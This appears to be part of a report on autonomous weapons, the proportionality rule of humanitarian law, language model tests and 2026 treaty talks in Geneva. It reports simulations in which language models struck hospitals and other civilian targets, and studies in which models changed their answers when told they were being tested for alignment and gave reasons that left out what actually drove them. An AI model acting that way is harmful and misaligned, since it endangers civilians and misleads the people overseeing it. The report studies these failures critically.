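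The design's main strength is that it keeps the legal tests separate from the learned parts. Even if nobody can follow how a neural network estimated the harm, an investigator could still see that an attack failed the proportionality test because *H* / *A* was 0.9 when *p* was 0.5. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) presents a framework of this kind for a whole targeting system. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) applies a weighting model to software that advises a person.

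But the formulas also settle questions that the treaty leaves open. One is how to weigh risk. If harm scores rise in proportion to the number of deaths, averaging treats strikes with the same average toll as equally bad. Kwik and colleagues also express the duty to minimise harm as choosing the attack with the lowest *H* / *A*. This picks the least harmful option when every option brings the same advantage, but otherwise it may not. An attack with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 40 would be chosen over one with a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, though it does twice the harm.

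They do not give a value for *p* or claim that anyone could build the whole system today. They aim to show that a programmer could write the legal tests down, and they succeed. But the difficult part of the judgment is left to the choice of *p* and the annotators' scores. Since experts in the experiments disagreed about how much harm a target justifies, a different group of annotators might produce a weapon that behaves differently.

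In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, Elliot Winter treats proportionality as a utilitarian idea and wants to count both sides in lives and injuries. The algorithms that produce the scores would be based on Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century methods for comparing pleasure with pain, but Winter leaves writing them to officials and programmers. On his account an attack must do more good than harm, so *p* would equal 1 once both sides have a common unit. The treaty bans "excessive" harm, which is not obviously the same standard. Winter also points out that states could use the design process to hold these weapons to a tougher standard than the law now requires, which in this model would mean choosing a lower *p*.

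### Language models

Limits and formulas go wrong when they leave out something that matters. A language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text, does not need a list of factors. Given a written description of the target, the surroundings and the mission, it produces a recommendation, usually with reasons. If the description mentions that the bridge is down, the model may well give the tanks less weight that day. It computes its recommendation using billions of learned numbers, none of which is labelled as the value of a civilian life.

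Armed forces are buying these models mainly as decision support systems. Drinkall lists several US contracts, including Thunderforge, a 2025 project in which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building a system to draft and compare military plans under human oversight. The published tests therefore mostly examine a model's advice or plans rather than its control of a weapon.

Some tests only show that models know the rule. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military documents, and the best, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4%. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian death is forbidden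 and that civilians have no protection. A model can answer correctly without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

Refusing unlawful orders is also easier than weighing. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which eight models received 322 requests for clear violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests. But refusing an order to bomb civilians requires no weighing, because the order already violates the principle of distinction.

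Drinkall instead tested how models act when they aren't asked about the law. In October 2025 he reported 90 simulated air wars, 30 each for GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. The wars were set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each war, one model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose up to three of 30 possible actions, including strikes on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals, and dual-use targets such as power stations.

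LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one purely civilian target in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 such strikes per simulation, out of as many as 252 actions. Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a fixed casualty value based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The models tended to pick more harmful targets as the wars went on, with the average value of their targets rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

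These results are worrying, but they don't measure proportionality. Drinkall did not score the military advantage of the strikes, so nobody can tell which attacks on power stations were excessive. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which he admits may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. The models are also old now.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the weighing itself. In January and February 2026, it gave nine models 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and measured how often their recommendations complied with the law where a legal constraint applied. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation across all the models, at 38% of the total. Models that recognised more of the legal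 constraints also complied more often, which suggests that many violations began when a model failed to notice a constraint.

The scoring deserves some caution. Three experts in military law turned proportionality into a checklist, and three of the nine language models under test applied it. A score of 92% therefore means agreement with one panel's checklist, and another panel might have set a different standard.

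Li and colleagues also tested three small models that can run on a laptop, which matters because a weapon that has lost contact with its base would have to carry its own model. The small models complied only 31.0% to 38.5% of the time, and sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning their legal protection. When the researchers compressed one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, to save memory, its score fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Small models may well have improved since, so these figures are not a guide to how a model carried by a weapon would perform at the end of 2026.

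### Why a good legal answer is not enough

A model could give good answers in all these tests and still be unreliable in the field, because the researchers had already put most of the relevant facts into a written description of the battlefield. A weapon would have to detect for itself that the bridge was down or that a bus was coming.

A model's answers in easy cases also reveal little about how it would handle hard ones. *Poli-Bias* (2026) includes a scenario in which a 2,000-pound bomb kills 106 civilians to hit one suspected militant, although experts say precision weapons could have achieved the same aim. The model's answer began by calling the strike a severe violation of the law and probably a war crime, whether the attacker was Saudi Arabia or Yemen. It is reassuring that swapping the countries did not change the verdict, but few lawyers would have needed long to reach it.

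The wording of a prompt can also change how much weight a model gives to civilian deaths. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they would be to start a war. The proportionality rule governs attacks during a war, not the decision to start one, but both involve trading lives for gains. He varied five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and sometimes added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

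The extra sentence lowered the average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 100. It also reduced the effect of a high chance of success on the answers from 1.14 standard deviations to 0.79, while the effect of a high civilian toll rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.88. The models' implied trade-off between success and civilian lives therefore changed even though the facts of the war did not, whereas a preset limit of five deaths stays the same until somebody changes it.

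A model's stated reasons don't show how it reached its answer either. Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out the cues that had influenced their answers. So a model might write a careful paragraph about excessive harm even though its answer depended mainly on the wording of its instructions.

In an article summarised by the Asser Institute (2023), a Dutch centre for international law, Taylor Woodcock concludes that decision support systems cannot make the contextual and value-based judgments that proportionality requires. The point about context has since become less convincing, because language models can take account of facts that nobody listed in advance, but the point about values remains. The think tank HCSS (2025) warns that decision support systems may reduce proportionality assessments to "mere numerical computations", and a model that answers in fluent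 prose still has the same problem.

Each of these designs requires someone to choose how many civilian lives a given advantage is worth. An officer does it by setting a limit for tanks, and Arkin's team did it by filling in a table. With a formula, whoever picks *p* and rates the examples makes the choice. With a language model, the choice is spread among the people who wrote the training text, those who decided which answers to reward and whoever wrote the instructions, and most of them never knew they were making it. An army's lawyers can read a limit of five deaths per tank and object that it is too high. To find a language model's limit, they would have to ask it about the same strike many times with different numbers of civilians, and they still couldn't be sure it would use the same limit in the field.

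## Judging every possible strike before the weapon is switched on

The ICRC argues that a person must judge, before activating an autonomous weapon, whether the strikes that follow will be proportionate. It would not leave that judgment to any of these designs. It set out this position in an October 2025 paper, which it reissued with minor updates that December.

The argument starts from the premise that only human beings can apply IHL, because states and armed groups are abstract entities. Humans must decide whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for the decision. But after activating an autonomous weapon, the user does not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess, before activation, the legality of every strike the weapon might carry out in its area while it is active.

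This argument doesn't depend on machines being bad at weighing. The ICRC accepts that they can do technical tasks, so software could estimate a blast radius or count the people in a street. A person would still have to judge whether the software was good enough for the attack to be lawful. On this view, a casualty limit or a device like Arkin's governor might prevent some unlawful strikes, but the officer would still have to make an assessment.

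Nobody could literally assess every possible strike. The ICRC softens the requirement by asking users to account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes and to predict the weapon's effects with reasonable certainty. A freak accident would therefore not make activating the weapon unlawful, which fits the treaty's reference to "expected" harm.

### When the attack begins

The proportionality rule applies to an "attack", but it is unclear what counts as an attack when a weapon can strike several times after one activation. The attack could be the whole operation or each individual strike, and it could begin at activation or only when something triggers the sensors. According to the ICRC, a separate attack occurs each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, and each of these attacks begins at activation.

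Suppose an officer releases ten loitering munitions against ten radars. Nine of the radars are in open country, but the tenth is next to an apartment block, and striking it would kill 30 people. If the whole operation is one attack, the officer weighs the 30 deaths against the destruction of all ten radars. If each strike is a separate attack, the officer weighs them against the destruction of the tenth radar alone, and may well have to keep the weapons away from it. Even then, the officer could count all ten radars if the strikes formed the kind of concerted attack that the ICRC allows an attacker to consider as a whole.

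When an attack begins matters because of the duty to cancel or suspend it. If an attack began only when the sensors found a target, a user could argue that there was nothing to cancel until it was too late. If the attack begins at activation, the duty applies throughout the weapon's flight.

The ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ, and its own reasons are not conclusive. It argues first that people must make the legal assessment and can do so only before activation. This assumes that the assessment is reserved for people, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Its second reason is that, under a 1996 protocol on mines, several rules that normally govern attacks apply as soon as someone lays a mine. This is a better reason, since mines are crude autonomous weapons and states agreed to the protocol. But they agreed to it for mines, and it does not follow that an attack by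 a drone begins at launch. The ICRC's view also has the odd consequence that an attack on a truck can begin before either a person or the weapon has detected the truck.

### What the user must do after launch

The user remains responsible after the assessment at activation. If a bus convoy enters the area an hour later, the user must do everything feasible to call off a strike that would now be disproportionate. The ICRC therefore wants a person to be able to monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon that does not allow this should be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves its military purpose.

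Such a mechanism may not help the people on the buses. A timer that disables the weapon after two hours will not react to a convoy that arrives after one hour. The ICRC says that technical features like this do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions.

The ICRC says that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse the user from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. On this view, a user could not escape the duty by arguing that it covers only what is feasible and that stopping a weapon that acts within seconds is not. If a remotely piloted drone could do the job and let its operator abort the strike, the attacker may have to use the drone. The ICRC's position seems right, since otherwise an army could reduce its legal duties by buying weapons it cannot stop.

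### A radar hunter over the desert and near a town

The difficulty of the advance assessment depends on where the weapon operates and for how long. Two hypothetical cases involve a loitering munition that searches for the signals of a certain type of military radar and dives on the source. In the first, an officer sends it over empty desert for 20 minutes. Reconnaissance has found two sites where the radar could be, and no civilians. In the second, the munition circles for six hours over an area that includes the edge of a town. The radar is on a truck and could be in any of 30 places. The number of people near each place changes during the day, so the officer considers each half-hour separately and allows for either few or many civilians.

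| | Desert, 20 minutes | Edge of town, six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Places the radar could be | 2 | 30 |
| Periods to consider | 1 | 12 |
| Levels of civilian presence | 1 | 2 |
| Combinations | 2 | 720 |

The officer could judge only the worst foreseeable strike instead of making 720 separate judgments, because if that strike would be lawful, so would the others. This check is easy in the desert. Near the town, the worst case might be a strike on a radar truck parked outside a school as the children leave, which might well be disproportionate, and the enemy may park the truck there on purpose.

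The military advantage changes as well. Suppose the officer wants to destroy the radar because friendly aircraft will fly past during the first hour. A strike in the fifth hour could kill just as many people but achieve much less. The officer therefore has to consider harm and advantage together, because the worst case isn't always the one with the most deaths. The officer also has to consider indirect harm, for example if one of the 30 places is beside an electricity substation.

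The officer can make the assessment manageable by restricting the weapon. Limiting it to one hour leaves two periods, and moving its area away from the town might leave five places. That reduces the 720 combinations to 20. If the officer also makes sure that no civilians are present, 10 combinations remain, and the officer has no direct harm to civilians to weigh in any of them.

### The limits the Red Cross wants in a treaty

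The ICRC wants a new treaty to limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many times it can strike. The treaty would let the weapon attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it.

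The restriction to objectives by nature exists because other objects can become civilian again between activation and the strike. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries troops and then returns to civilian use. A radar's status is much more stable, although its military value still changes.

The treaty would also ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first kind targets people, whose legal status can change within seconds, for example when a soldier surrenders. The second kind is any weapon whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A user who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot judge its strikes in advance. The second ban would probably rule out letting a language model choose targets, at least while nobody can reliably predict how civilian deaths would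 affect its choices.

The ICRC's requirement that civilians be absent matters most for proportionality because it largely removes the need to weigh lives against military gains, as in Schmitt's desert and high-seas examples. An attack could still cause indirect harm, such as a power cut in a distant hospital, and civilians could arrive unexpectedly. Unlike Schmitt, the ICRC would confine all autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

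Under this limit, an autonomous weapon could not destroy a vital radar that stood near an empty farm shed, even though a pilot could lawfully do so and accept damage to the shed. The ICRC can defend the limit as a simple rule that armies would find harder to interpret loosely than the word "excessive". But it is still a proposal for new law. The ICRC says its proposed limits are grounded in existing rules, but also that they would add to those rules, and that states disagree about what existing law requires.

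### The case for relying on existing law

The ICRC does not ask for a person to approve every strike. In September 2026, it addressed the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC said that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but that IHL does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself.

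Israel told the same session that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully. It also wanted the text to keep the word "anticipated", because the law requires foresight, not perfect prediction.

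Russia's delegate went further at a preparatory meeting the following week, saying that IHL fully applies to these weapons and that there are no convincing arguments for new restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia agrees that human control is important for compliance, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

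There is a good argument for relying on existing law. IHL has always allowed some delay between an attacker's judgment and the impact. Artillery crews, for example, fire at positions that someone observed earlier. The legal test is whether the attacker's expectations were reasonable, and there is no maximum age for the information behind them. An autonomous weapon lengthens the delay and leaves the exact target open. This makes a reasonable expectation harder to form, but it is still easy enough in the desert case.

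The argument is weaker if the human judgment happens mainly at the design stage. An engineer might decide years in advance that destroying a radar is worth two civilian lives, but cannot know whether friendly aircraft will still need to get past a particular radar. Either an officer must judge that much later, at activation, as the ICRC wants, or the weapon must judge it in flight. A government that relies on design and planning therefore still has to say whether it would let the weapon make that judgment, even if it holds that existing law applies.

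The United Kingdom and Canada took positions in between. The UK said that human judgment is critical and that Article 57 requires judgments about expected effects and anticipated advantage. But it warned against focusing on one moment in a weapon's life, because the rules and technical controls around the weapon also help ensure compliance. Canada said that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack, depending on the context. Bangladesh worried that wording about indirect control could let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

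### What states agreed in Geneva

States have accepted a general role for human judgment since 2019. That year they adopted guiding principles that, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, affirm that the law of armed conflict applies and that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use these weapons. The expert group's 2019 report added that "human judgement is essential" to ensure that the weapons' use complies with international law. The ICRC quotes this sentence to support its position, but the sentence does not specify when a person must exercise judgment or how much they must know about the strike, so Israel could accept it too.

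Later drafts were more specific. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with the law, including proportionality. It said states should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, and should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. These are most of the ICRC's limits, but the draft did not confine the weapons to places without civilians, so a commander following it could still have to weigh civilian deaths before sending a weapon to the edge of a town.

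By August 2026, the passage on human judgment was in paragraph 36 of a draft report. The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but asked to add a ban on weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature, which it said earlier versions had contained. It did not ask to add its requirement that civilians be absent.

Much of the September session was about the wording of paragraph 36. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase suggested continuous human control over the weapon. The UK also supported it. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the original but would accept the new order, though Canada would do so only if the paragraph still left people to determine how much control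 was needed.

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But it says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text by removing references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, among other things. The loss of predictability affects proportionality because a user can judge a weapon's strikes in advance only if its behaviour is predictable. But In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, which preserves part of the idea of predictability.

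IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the two countries also forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. If the requirement meant a review before each strike, it went further than the ICRC, which argues for a human assessment before the weapon is activated.

Türkiye was willing to join the consensus only if the report was understood to create no new obligations. In a statement recorded in another United Nations transcript, it said that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. States could therefore agree on the phrase without agreeing with the ICRC about what the law requires.

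The next decision was up to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70). But the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough to open negotiations.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.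 States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding.

Løvold considers this a failure that lets Russia or the United States veto any later move towards binding rules. Both countries already had that veto, and the new task is slightly more ambitious than the expert group's previous one, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. But the decision contains none of the ICRC's limits on targets, time or area, and does not specify who must weigh civilian harm or when.

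For now, armed forces that want more detail than IHL provides must rely on national policy. The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define an appropriate level for a weapon circling near a town. The directive may soon change. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that also draws on the *Washington Post*, writes that President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, to be finished within 90 days. Several provisions of the 2023 version resemble those that American and Russian diplomats had removed from the text in Geneva. By late September, the US government had not published a new version.
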